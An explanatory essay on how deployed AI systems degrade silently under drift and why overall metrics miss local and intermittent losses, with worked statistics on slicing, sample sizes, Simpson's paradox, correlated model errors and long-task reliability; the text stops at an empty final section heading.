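# Silent failures under drift: how overall metrics miss local and intermittent degradation

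## What drift is and what makes a failure silent

A deployed AI system can get worse without anyone noticing. Conventional software tends to crash or return an error message when it breaks, but a predictive model or chatbot that has deteriorated still returns answers in the usual form at the usual speed. Its operators have to infer from statistics whether those answers are good. A *silent failure* occurs when a system's outputs get worse but it keeps answering normally and no alarm fires.

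In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) trained a simple model on invented loan applications, then gradually changed the rule for correct decisions in one group that made up 2% of the applicants. Accuracy fell to zero in that group but by only about two points overall, a drop that an operator who watches only the overall figure could easily miss. The group is an example of a *slice*, a definable part of the traffic or population, such as one age group, one type of hardware or one kind of request.

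### Where drift comes from

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs a system receives, in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, or in the system itself. For an input X and correct output Y, the data that reach a model follow a joint distribution P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either factor can change.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, but the correct output for a given input does not. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial data streams, gives the example of car recognition, where the weather changes the pictures but not what counts as a car. Such a shift does harm only if the model handles the new inputs badly.

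In *concept drift*, the correct output for a given input changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that new medical guidelines can cause this, so that the right answer for a patient differs from last year's answer for a patient with the same test results. The paper also lists a mixed case, label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but the people who have it still look the same. Flu season is the standard example. By Bayes' rule, it changes both factors, because more patients come in coughing and each cough is more likely to mean flu.

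Textbook accounts usually stop there because they assume a fixed model, but commercial services change often. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium, and users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Such a change can lower quality even if users' requests and the correct answers stay the same.

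Data corruption resembles drift but calls for the opposite response. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from drift as an upstream fault that alters the recorded inputs. A detector that monitors the error rate cannot tell it from concept drift. But the relation the model should learn has not changed, so retraining on the corrupted data fits the model to the fault.

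Drift also varies in timing. It can be abrupt, or it can be incremental, with a slight change at every step. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while, and in recurrent drift, an old pattern returns.

### What a monitor does

Operators look for drift with a monitor, a program that runs on a schedule alongside the system. Microsoft's documentation for *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes the usual steps. The monitor collects the model's inputs and outputs and computes a summary figure over a *window*, which is a span of time or a number of cases. It compares that figure with the same summary from a *reference period*, which represents normal operation, and sends an alert if the difference exceeds a limit the operator has set. In Microsoft's example, a monitor that runs on January 31 compares the data since January 24 with the data from January 1 to January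 24.

For performance, Dolin and colleagues write the comparison as a statistical test of whether

M(t₀) − M(t₁) > τ,

where M is a measure such as accuracy, t₀ lies before deployment and t₁ after it, and τ is the largest drop that the operator will accept. Nobody observes M directly. The monitor has only an estimate from a finite sample, so it needs a second limit, the critical value, which fixes how strong the evidence must be before the alarm goes off. The two limits answer separate questions (how much decline matters, and how sure one wants to be), and a single dashboard threshold often blurs them.

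The reference period matters as much as the limits. Microsoft lets operators use either training data or recent production data as the reference. Recent data keep the comparison relevant, but a slow decline then enters the reference too, so each week looks much like the weeks just before it. Practitioners consulted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology at three workshops in 2025 named baselines and thresholds as an open gap (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

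### Why the correct answers arrive late

To compute accuracy, a monitor needs *labels*, the correct outputs for the cases it is scoring. In most applications, labels arrive some time after the output, and this gap is called *label delay*. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer reports the charge, which takes days or weeks. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts the wait at months to years for insurance claims and for many clinical outcomes. Some labels never arrive, and the formal set-up in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) allows for this by giving every case a label arrival time that can be infinite. For a chatbot's free-form answer, there may be no label unless somebody pays an expert to write one.

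When labels arrive late, the operator has what Sadeghian and colleagues call two clocks. If labels take d days to arrive, the newest accuracy figure describes the system as it was d days ago, while statistics computed only from the inputs are up to date.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how label delays affect drift detection in a simulation of 20 steps, each about 1.7 days long. The detector raised an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alarm came shortly after the decline began. With a one-week delay it came several steps later, and with a one-month delay it never came during the test. That last result is largely due to the simulation's length, because a month's delay took up 18 of the 20 steps and the detector received labels for only the first two. In a longer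 run it might well have raised an alarm, but by then the model would have been making worse predictions for over a month.

### What operators watch instead

While labels are missing, operators fall back on quantities that they can measure at once. The most common are statistics on the inputs. Banks often use the population stability index, which sorts an input's values into bins and compares the share pᵢ in each bin now with the share qᵢ in the reference period:

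PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

By convention, an index value above 0.2 indicates a significant shift. Solozobov notes that such thresholds have no theoretical grounding and no known error rates. They are also fairly coarse, since an input split evenly between two values would have to move to about a 72/28 split before the index passed 0.2.

A more basic limit of input statistics is that they cannot detect concept drift that leaves the input distribution, P(X), unchanged, because any statistic computed from X alone then has the same distribution before and after the drift. Solozobov tested this on a public set of about 590,000 card transactions, injecting different kinds of drift and withholding the labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected the covariate shift in every monitoring window but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.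 Fraudsters exploit this limit by making their transactions resemble legitimate ones. Input monitors also raise alarms for many shifts that do no harm.

Many models attach a probability, or confidence, to each answer. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For a calibrated model, average confidence over a window estimates accuracy without labels. But calibration can go out of date. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) lists changes in patient populations, disease prevalence and clinical workflow among the causes in medicine. A fixed model's confidence depends only on the input, so under pure concept drift its average confidence stays the same while accuracy falls.

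*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) measures how far a model's stated uncertainty can diverge from its error rate. One model, trained on Telegram data from January, ran unchanged until May. Its true error rate rose from 13.4% to 34.6%, while its average stated uncertainty, one minus the probability of its top answer, rose only from 21.2% to 24.2%. Its uncertainty was therefore too high in January and too low by May, and it dipped slightly between March and May as errors kept rising. On Reddit data from 2019 to 2023, the error rate rose from 15.3% to 34.5% and the uncertainty from 24.1% to 26.8%. Ranking the Reddit years by uncertainty gave nearly the same order as ranking them by error rate (a rank correlation of 0.90), so confidence can indicate the direction of a change while badly understating its size.

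Drift can also make the ranking of individual predictions by confidence wrong. In tests on film ratings, *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) found that a confidence score based on the amount of data on a user and a film became misleading over time. Pairs with plenty of data scored high even when the user's preferences had shifted.

Operators also watch error codes and response times, which show whether the system answered but not how well. They collect user ratings too, but participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and mainly unhappy users to reply. That would make the level of the ratings hard to interpret.

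### Three ways a failure stays silent

A failure can go unnoticed because no measure covers the affected quality, a measure covers it but averaging hides the change, or a measure changes and people mistake the change for noise.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) gives a clear example of missing measurement, from load-testing a service that routes requests to several language models. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, each read the history, added its own turn and wrote the history back, so the later write erased the earlier one. Parts of the conversation were lost, and the model's replies got worse. Every request still returned a success code, and response times and health checks looked normal. The engineers found the bug only because they happened to be running a benchmark for consistency across long conversations.

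Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, formally defines this situation as one in which the system is failing but every measure the operator has deployed stays within its normal range. She then asks whether any function of the available signals could have revealed the failure. For the lost conversation turns, one could have, and the remedy is to install the missing check. For concept drift in card fraud, none can until labels arrive, so the operator has to obtain a new kind of evidence, for instance by paying investigators to examine a sample of transactions. In this sense, a failure is silent relative to the monitors in place, and an audit or a run of complaints usually reveals it weeks or months later.

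Averaging hides failures that the operator does measure. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) observes that performance loss after deployment is rarely uniform, and that some subgroups can lose a great deal while others lose nothing. *Coarse monitoring* averages over so many cases, or so long a period, that such changes disappear. The hidden degradation can take two forms, which have to be looked for differently. *Localized degradation* is confined to one or a few slices, like the 2% of loan applicants. It is steady within the slice, so splitting the data by the right attribute reveals it. *Intermittent degradation* comes and goes, or affects only some requests of the same kind. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 fault after which the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Splitting the data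 by type of request does not isolate a fault like that, and an engineer who tries to reproduce a complaint may get a good answer, so repeated trials of the same request are more informative.

People also see some signals and discount them, often with good reason, because every estimate from a finite sample varies by chance. For a true accuracy p and a window of n independent cases, the standard error of measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy and 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, so measured accuracy will usually fall between about 88% and 92% even when nothing is wrong. If the reference period also has 1,000 cases, about one comparison in fifteen will show a drop of two points or more by chance. Language models add further variation because the same request can produce different answers.

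Frequent checking produces more false alarms. A monitor that tests once a day at the conventional 5% level will raise about 18 a year on a system that has not changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that such daily tests will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. People who receive these alarms learn to ignore them, and Microsoft advises its customers to choose thresholds with this alert fatigue in mind.

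More data will normally settle whether a change is real. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, while the effect of a lasting decline stays the same size, so an unsure operator can wait and look again. Waiting works badly when a fault affects different cases at different times. Anthropic wrote that the first user complaints in August 2025 were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation". It had the same difficulty in March 2026, when separate changes to Claude Code began to affect different slices of traffic on different schedules. Anthropic found that their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

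## Why an average hides local and intermittent degradation

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If slice k receives a share sₖ of the traffic and the system gets a fraction aₖ of its cases right, overall accuracy is

A = Σ sₖaₖ.

Suppose accuracy falls by d in a slice with share s, while the other slices and the mix of traffic stay the same. Only one term of the sum moves, so

fall in A = s · d.

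The dilution formula multiplies the accuracy drop in a slice by the slice's share of traffic to give the drop in overall accuracy. If a system is 90% accurate everywhere and a fault cuts accuracy to 50% in a slice with 2% of the traffic, overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, to 89.2%. People in the slice get five times as many wrong answers as before. Even if every answer in the slice were wrong, as in the loan experiment by Giobergia and colleagues, overall accuracy would still be 88.2%.

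The average also understates losses in large slices. Singh and colleagues tested a model for predicting unplanned readmissions, developed at an academic hospital, at a safety-net hospital, where its average accuracy was 6.1 points lower. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points in one subgroup, which made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. If the subgroup's share was similar at both hospitals, it accounts for about 6.4 points by the dilution formula, slightly more than the whole average loss, so accuracy did not fall for the other patients as a group. The researchers found that emergency department visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the count, changes in the patient mix no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

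### How many labelled cases an alarm needs

Whether an operator can detect a fall of 0.8 points depends on the number of labelled cases. In a window of 1,000 cases, the fall is smaller than the standard error of 0.95 points. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the usual formula for the number of cases needed.

Before the decline, accuracy is p₀ and a single right-or-wrong outcome has standard deviation σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)). Let σ₁ be the standard deviation after the decline. If accuracy is still p₀, its measured value over n independent cases has standard error σ₀/√n. To hold the false alarm rate at α, the operator sets the alarm line z_α standard errors below p₀. For a one-sided rate of 5%, z_α is 1.645.

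After the decline, measured accuracy scatters around p₀ − sd with standard error σ₁/√n. For the alarm to go off with a given power, this new centre has to lie z_β of the new standard errors below the line, and for 80% power z_β is 0.842. The fall has to cover both distances:

sd ≥ (z_α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √n.

Overall accuracy barely moves, so σ₁ is nearly equal to σ₀. Solving for n then gives

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² · p₀(1 − p₀) / (s²d²).

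In the example, this is 6.18 × 0.09 / 0.008², or about 8,700 labelled cases. Using the slightly larger variance after the decline gives 8,900. Because n is proportional to 1/(s²d²), halving the slice's share of traffic quadruples the number of cases needed, so detecting the same fault in 1% of traffic would take about 35,000.

With only 1,000 cases, the power is about 22%. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same reasoning to find the smallest drop that a window can reliably reveal. For 1,000 cases at 90% accuracy, that drop is about 2.4 points, so even the complete failure of a 2% slice would lower overall accuracy by less than this.

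The figure of 8,700 is a low estimate for two reasons. First, it holds only if the baseline of 90% is known exactly. An operator who compares two windows of equal size needs about 17,400 cases in each. Second, it holds only if cases are independent, but requests from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. With ten requests per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which raises the requirement from 8,700 to about 16,500.

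An operator needs fewer test questions to detect a change in accuracy if the system answers the same ones before and after an update. Only the scores that flip, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, then count. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the true accuracy has not changed, the variance of the measured difference is the flip rate divided by n, the number of questions. With two independent samples of n questions each, the variance would be 2p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy, and this is usually much larger.

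They put 25,282 questions to Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, before and after a change that stored some of its intermediate results in 8-bit numbers. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, almost the same as in the example. That fall is about 1.8 standard errors if one treats the two scores as independent, but more than four if one compares them question by question. The loss was uneven. Mathematics questions, a fifth of the total, lost two points and account for about half of the overall fall, while accuracy on a small set of reasoning problems rose slightly. Some flips are harmless, since rerunning the unchanged model flipped 1.3% of the scores.

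An operator who watches the affected slice by itself is looking for a fall of 40 points, and a handful of cases can reveal it. With so few cases the normal approximation is poor. It calls for six, which is too few, because errors come in whole numbers. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, solved the same problem for small medical trials with exact binomial probabilities. If each case is wrong with probability e, the chance of at least c errors in n cases is

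P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(n, k) · eᵏ · (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from c to n.

A'Hern's table gives eight cases, with an alarm at three or more errors, for telling a 10% error rate from a 50% one at the same 5% level and 80% power. This rule has a false alarm rate of 3.8% and a power of 86%. With nine cases, three or more errors would happen by chance slightly more than 5% of the time, so the alarm has to move up to four errors, and the power drops to 75%. The documentation of the statistics package SAS calls this pattern a "sawtooth". Because of it, the exact power of any rule for a small slice needs to be checked.

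Eight cases from a 2% slice are enough to detect the fault, and they arrive within 400 requests on average, while the overall metric needs 8,700 requests. If people label the answers by hand and can pick out the slice beforehand, they need 8 labels instead of 8,700. With a window of 1,000 requests, the overall metric has a 22% chance of detecting the fault. That window contains about 20 cases from the slice, and exactly 20 cases, with an alarm at five errors, would detect the fault 99% of the time.

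### When losses cancel

The example so far assumes that accuracy on the other 98% of traffic stays constant. If it rose by 0.82 points, from 90% to about 90.8%, the overall figure would not change. An ordinary model update could easily produce that gain. More data would not make the degradation visible in the average, because the average has not changed.

A change in the mix of requests can hide even more degradation. In the table below, accuracy falls on both kinds of request, but overall accuracy rises.

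| | Share before | Accuracy before | Share after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 70% | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| Complex requests | 30% | 76% | 10% | 66% |
| All requests | 100% | 90% | 100% | 91.2% |

The total rises because simple requests, which the system still handles better, now make up more of the traffic. There is no contradiction, because the totals before and after weight the request types differently. This is *Simpson's paradox*, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) defines as the reversal of a relationship when a population is divided into subpopulations. The British statistician Edward Simpson described the effect in 1951. According to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), he thought it merely worth noting, and it became a "paradox" only in the 1970s.

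Milder versions are probably easier to overlook. If complex requests had shrunk to 20% of traffic instead of 10%, overall accuracy would have visibly fallen, by 1.6 points to 88.4%, but still by less than in either slice. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) attributes such reversals to an unequal mix, as in the table, and to effects that differ between groups, as when one slice improves while another gets worse. Both causes can occur together.

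The decline may itself change the mix of requests, since people whose complex requests keep failing have a reason to stop sending them. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes this behaviour at Google, where some users give up during an outage, which makes its measured impact smaller. A chatbot's average score could likewise improve if its failures drive away its most demanding users.

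To separate the two effects, the operator can hold the mix fixed:

A′ − A = Σ sₖ(aₖ′ − aₖ) + Σ (sₖ′ − sₖ)aₖ′,

where primes mark the later period. The first sum is the change in accuracy at the old mix and comes to −4.4 points in the table. The second is the effect of the new mix, +5.6 points, and together they give the observed rise of 1.2. Singh and colleagues split the change in the other order, applying the new mix first, which here gives +4.0 points for the mix and −2.8 for accuracy. Both splits are valid, but the size of the "real" decline depends on the convention, so an operator should choose one and keep to it.

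Holding the request mix fixed also prevents false alarms. If complex requests had grown from 30% to 40% of traffic, overall accuracy would have dropped to 88% without the system getting worse at anything. But the correction works only for attributes the operator has recorded, and it can still hide changes in small slices. A slice with a 2% share moves the fixed-mix average by only 2% of the slice's own change.

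### Faults that come and go

The dilution formula also applies to time. If accuracy falls by d for a fraction f of a window with steady traffic, the window's average falls by f · d. For example, if a fault drops the whole system's accuracy from 90% to 50% for 14.4 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, it lowers monthly accuracy by 0.8 points, as much as a permanent drop of the same size in 2% of the traffic.

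Many faults are both local and intermittent, so their effect on the average is reduced by both fractions. If the 2% slice is at 50% accuracy for only a quarter of the month, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points, and the operator needs sixteen times as many cases to detect the drop, about 139,000. The three Claude Code changes that InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes were faults of this kind.

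Monthly averages also fail to distinguish between problems that need different fixes. In one month at Google, the file service Drive and the messaging service Hangouts had the same average availability, meaning the proportion of users' active time when the service worked. Hauer and colleagues found that a single four-hour episode had lowered Hangouts' average, while Drive had short failures throughout the month.

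They made the difference visible by computing availability over every window length from one minute up to the full period and keeping the worst window of each length:

worst(w) = min A(t, t + w) over all start times t.

When availability in the worst window is plotted against window length w, the curve bends sharply near the duration of a single long episode but stays smooth if failures are scattered. In one example quarter, availability was 99.991% overall but 92% in the worst minute, and the curve bent at about two hours. Two hours at 92% lower a quarterly average by only about 0.007 percentage points.

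Google could use one-minute windows because its servers log the success or failure of every request. Labels for the quality of an AI system's answers are much scarcer. If a system's true accuracy stays at 90% and each four-hour window has 100 labelled answers, the measured accuracy in each window has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the 180 measurements in a month would then typically be around 82%. An operator therefore has to compare the worst window with the lowest accuracy that chance alone would typically produce across that many windows. Repeated checks on a live monitor need a similar allowance.

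### Failed requests and affected users

A low failure rate per request can still mean that many people meet a failure. If each request fails independently with probability q, a user who makes m requests meets at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

For q = 0.8% and m = 50, this is about 33%. The 0.8% rate comes from Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults. The first fault initially sent that share of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs.

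Independence is a poor assumption there because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a server that had handled one request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. The next table fixes the request-level rate at 0.8% and the number of requests at 50 per user, and varies only how requests are grouped.

| How requests reach servers | Users with at least one misrouted request | Misrouted requests per affected user |
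|---|---|---|
| Each request separately | 33% | 1.2 |
| Each conversation of 10 requests together | 3.9% | about 10 |
| All 50 requests together | 0.8% | 50 |

In every row, the average user has 0.4 misrouted requests, so a request-level dashboard would show the same number, but the harm is very different. Suppose the wrong servers answer correctly half the time and the right ones 90% of the time. A user normally gets about five wrong answers in 50, so with independent routing, the effect of one or two misrouted requests goes unnoticed. A user stuck on a wrong server gets about 25 wrong answers, and asking again does not help. That user can be confident that something has broken, while overall accuracy has fallen by only about a third of a percentage point and nearly everyone else sees normal service.

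According to Anthropic, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The closeness to 33% is a coincidence, because the misrouting rate rose to 16% in the worst hour, the fault lasted for weeks, and users of a programming assistant differ widely in how many messages they send. The two figures still show how much the request-level and user-level rates of one incident can differ.

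Request-level averages also give heavy users more weight. Hauer and colleagues found that the most active 1% of users of one Google application generated 62% of all events. A fault that affected everyone else would touch 99% of users but only 38% of events. The bias can also exaggerate a problem. At one large Gmail customer, an outside application kept retrying failed synchronisations for a few users with large mailboxes. The request-level average dropped sharply, although those users could still read their mail.

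Google's remedy was to count minutes instead of requests. The time between two requests counts as working if the first succeeded and as broken if it failed, and long gaps count as neither. The measure adds up these minutes over all users, so a burst of retries lasting a few minutes adds only a few minutes. An AI service could calculate something similar from scored conversations, or report the share of users whose error rate has jumped. That share would easily reveal the degradation in the last row of the table, but not in the first, where almost no individual user's record looks unusual.

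### The case for coarse metrics

The calculations so far are a reason to watch small groups, but figures for small groups are noisy. For a healthy 2% slice in a window of 1,000 cases, the standard error is 6.7 points, so a drop from 95% one week to 85% the next is little evidence of a real change. Combining attributes makes the groups smaller and the problem worse. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examined how much equally good clinical models disagree about the same patients. Statistical power was adequate for 75% of groups defined by a single attribute, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. The group with the largest estimated problem also had a very uncertain estimate.

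If a group is too small, even the worst possible result cannot prove that a model treats it unequally. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the size below which this happens. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators tend to drop groups that are too small or merge them into a category such as "other". Merging can hide a small group's failures in the category's average, which is the problem that evaluating groups separately was meant to avoid.

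The same paper proposes using a regression to share information across groups, and reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 cases. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines each group's own result with a prediction from such a regression, which gives consistently narrower intervals than using the group's data alone.

These methods suit a report on where a system is generally weak, but they can understate a sudden local fault because they pull estimates for unusual groups towards the others. Suppose accuracy normally varies between slices with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the system gets four of eight cases right in one slice while its accuracy on similar slices is 90%. A simple estimator gives the slice's own data a weight of 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.09/8), or about 18%, so the resulting estimate is 83%. That may be the best guess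 for an arbitrary slice, but an operator looking for faults should also test the raw count.

Testing many slices increases the number of false alarms. Ten attributes with five values each define 50 slices by one attribute, 1,125 by two and 15,000 by three. The eight-case rule has a false alarm rate of 3.8%, so checking 1,000 healthy slices produces about 38 false alarms each time, and the alarm for a real fault would be mixed in with them.

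The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies it when comparing each group of patients with all other patients. For 1,000 slices, the 5% level becomes 0.005% per slice, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

With this correction, the exact binomial calculation for the running example requires 26 cases from the slice, with an alarm at 11 errors. Collecting those cases takes about 1,300 requests overall, which is more than three times the 400 required without the correction but less than a sixth of the 8,700 required for the overall metric. The number of cases required grows slowly with the number of tests, and correcting for a million slices would raise it only to about 40. The next table repeats the comparison for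 slices with other shares of requests, using the same fall in slice accuracy from 90% to 50%.

| Slice's share of traffic | Requests needed, overall metric | Requests needed, slice alone | Requests needed, slice alone, corrected for 1,000 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 16 | 52 |
| 2% | 8,700 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 0.5% | 139,000 | 1,600 | 5,200 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 million | 8,000 | 26,000 |

With the correction, slicing detects a fault faster than the overall metric when the faulty slice has less than roughly 15% of the traffic, and the advantage grows as the slice gets smaller. Slicing does badly when a decline is mild and widespread. If every slice loses 0.8 points, the overall metric still needs 8,700 requests to detect the decline. A test on a single 2% slice would need 8,700 cases from that slice, or 435,000 requests in total, even without a correction.

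Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with up to 20 test sets. A test that pooled all the questions was the most powerful when every set got slightly worse, and a test based on the largest single drop was best when only one did. They recommend running both, plus a third that combines evidence from the separate sets, and flagging the model if any of the three detects a decline. This approach is sensible for monitoring too, since it is easy to allow for the extra false alarms from a few tests.

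Operators who can tolerate a few false alarms can use less strict methods than Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms. Alpha-investing starts with a total permitted error, which each test reduces and each discovery increases. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compared all three methods on census data and favoured alpha-investing, because the paper's search examined the most suspicious slices first and alpha-investing can take advantage of that order.

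All these corrections assume that the faulty slice is on the list. Often it is not, because nobody recorded the attribute or thought of the combination. Software can search for unknown slices by clustering the system's errors, but *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that the results can mislead. For example, a cluster of errors on night photographs may suggest that the system fails on night photographs in general, even when it handles them well overall. Any group that a search selects for its errors will look bad in the data used to find it.

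Singh and colleagues avoid this by using one part of the data to find a suspicious subgroup and the other to test it, so chance errors that influenced the choice of subgroup cannot also count as evidence. This leaves fewer cases for the test. The operator must also decide beforehand the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline that warrant an alarm. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each of two settings, the method detected a real change in a small subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for the two standard methods tested. Dolin and colleagues consider it an open problem to design sensitive and statistically valid tests that use limited data to detect declines that build up slowly within a subgroup.

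## How gradual drift becomes sudden breakdown

The averages in the previous section hid losses that some users were already suffering. A decline can also stay hidden when one part of the system gets worse and another compensates. Nobody is harmed until the spare margin runs out, and after that a small further decline can do a lot of damage.

### Redundancy

Suppose three models answer the same yes/no question and the system returns the majority answer. It fails only when at least two of the three are wrong. If each model is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then

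P(failure) = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

At e = 1%, the system fails on 0.03% of questions. At e = 10%, it still fails on only 2.8%, although each model errs ten times as often. Failure then rises faster, to 10.4% at e = 20% and 21.6% at e = 30%. The curve has no jump, but its slope, 6e(1 − e), increases from 0.06 at e = 1% to almost 1 at e = 20%, where the majority vote barely dampens further increases in model error.

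If one of the three models starts to answer every question wrongly, the other two must both be right, and the failure rate becomes 2e − e². At e = 1%, that is about 2%. The system is still 98% accurate, but it has no redundancy left. A software workaround at Anthropic similarly hid a deeper fault until engineers removed the workaround in 2025.

An operator can detect this erosion without labels by counting how often the three models disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 3% of questions when each model's error rate e is 1%, and on 27% when e is 10%.

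All of these figures assume independence. A simple way to relax the assumption is to suppose that on a share ρ of questions the models all succeed or all fail together, which makes ρ the correlation between any two models' errors:

P(failure) = ρe + (1 − ρ)(3e² − 2e³).

At e = 1%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the failure rate from 0.03% to 0.13%, and a correlation of 0.39 raises it to 0.41%. The larger value is realistic for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges, which are language models used to score the outputs of other AI systems. The judges had to decide how one sentence bears on another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

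k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of that gap.

Pairwise correlations can still understate the risk that all models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Whatever it is, it limits the accuracy of any vote or routing rule that returns one of the models' own answers, because such a rule can't be right when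 all the models are wrong.

Shared errors also make disagreement between models a less reliable sign of failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In the three-model example at e = 10%, a correlation of 0.39 doubles the failure rate to 5.6%. It also reduces disagreements from 27% to 16% of questions, so an operator who watches only disagreements would think the system had improved.

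The correlation between models' errors can also drift. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. A company that upgrades its three models one by one could therefore lose redundancy even as each model improves. Choosing models for their diversity helps, though usually not by much. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable ones on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was 0.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. It was largest, at 4.3 per 100, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse ensembles also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.

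### Long tasks

In a task with many steps, one failed step can ruin the result. If all n steps must succeed, and each does so independently with probability r, the task succeeds with probability rⁿ. A task with fifty steps that are each 99% reliable succeeds 61% of the time. If the reliability of each step falls to 98%, the task succeeds only 36% of the time, a drop of about 24 points.

The damage depends on task length. The same one-point decline in per-step success lowers the success rate from 95% to 90% on five-step tasks, and from 13% to 2% on 200-step tasks. Users with long tasks may find that the system has stopped working, while users with short tasks see little change. Reporting success rates separately by task length would show the difference.

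Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Task length is measured by the time a human would need. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, an agent's success rate declines exponentially with task length, and the agent has a half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. If drift cuts the half-life from two hours to one, success on two-hour tasks falls from 50% to 25%, but on 15-minute tasks only from 92% to 84%.

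Constant risk is a simplification, and Ord abandoned it in 2026 after later analyses suggested that risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot show whether risk declines within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have steps that are 99.9% reliable and the other half have steps that are 97% reliable. Most of the hard tasks fail early, so the attempts still running are mostly easy ones, and the average risk per step falls even though it is constant within every task. Average success at 50 steps is then 58%, whereas a calculation from the average step reliability gives 46%.

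The formula can also be too optimistic. Zhao ran four experiments on two openly available reasoning models, using tasks whose steps could be checked individually. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. A test on short tasks may therefore overstate r for long ones. But an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than rⁿ. The formula also leaves out small errors that accumulate without ending the task.

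### Cut-offs and capacity

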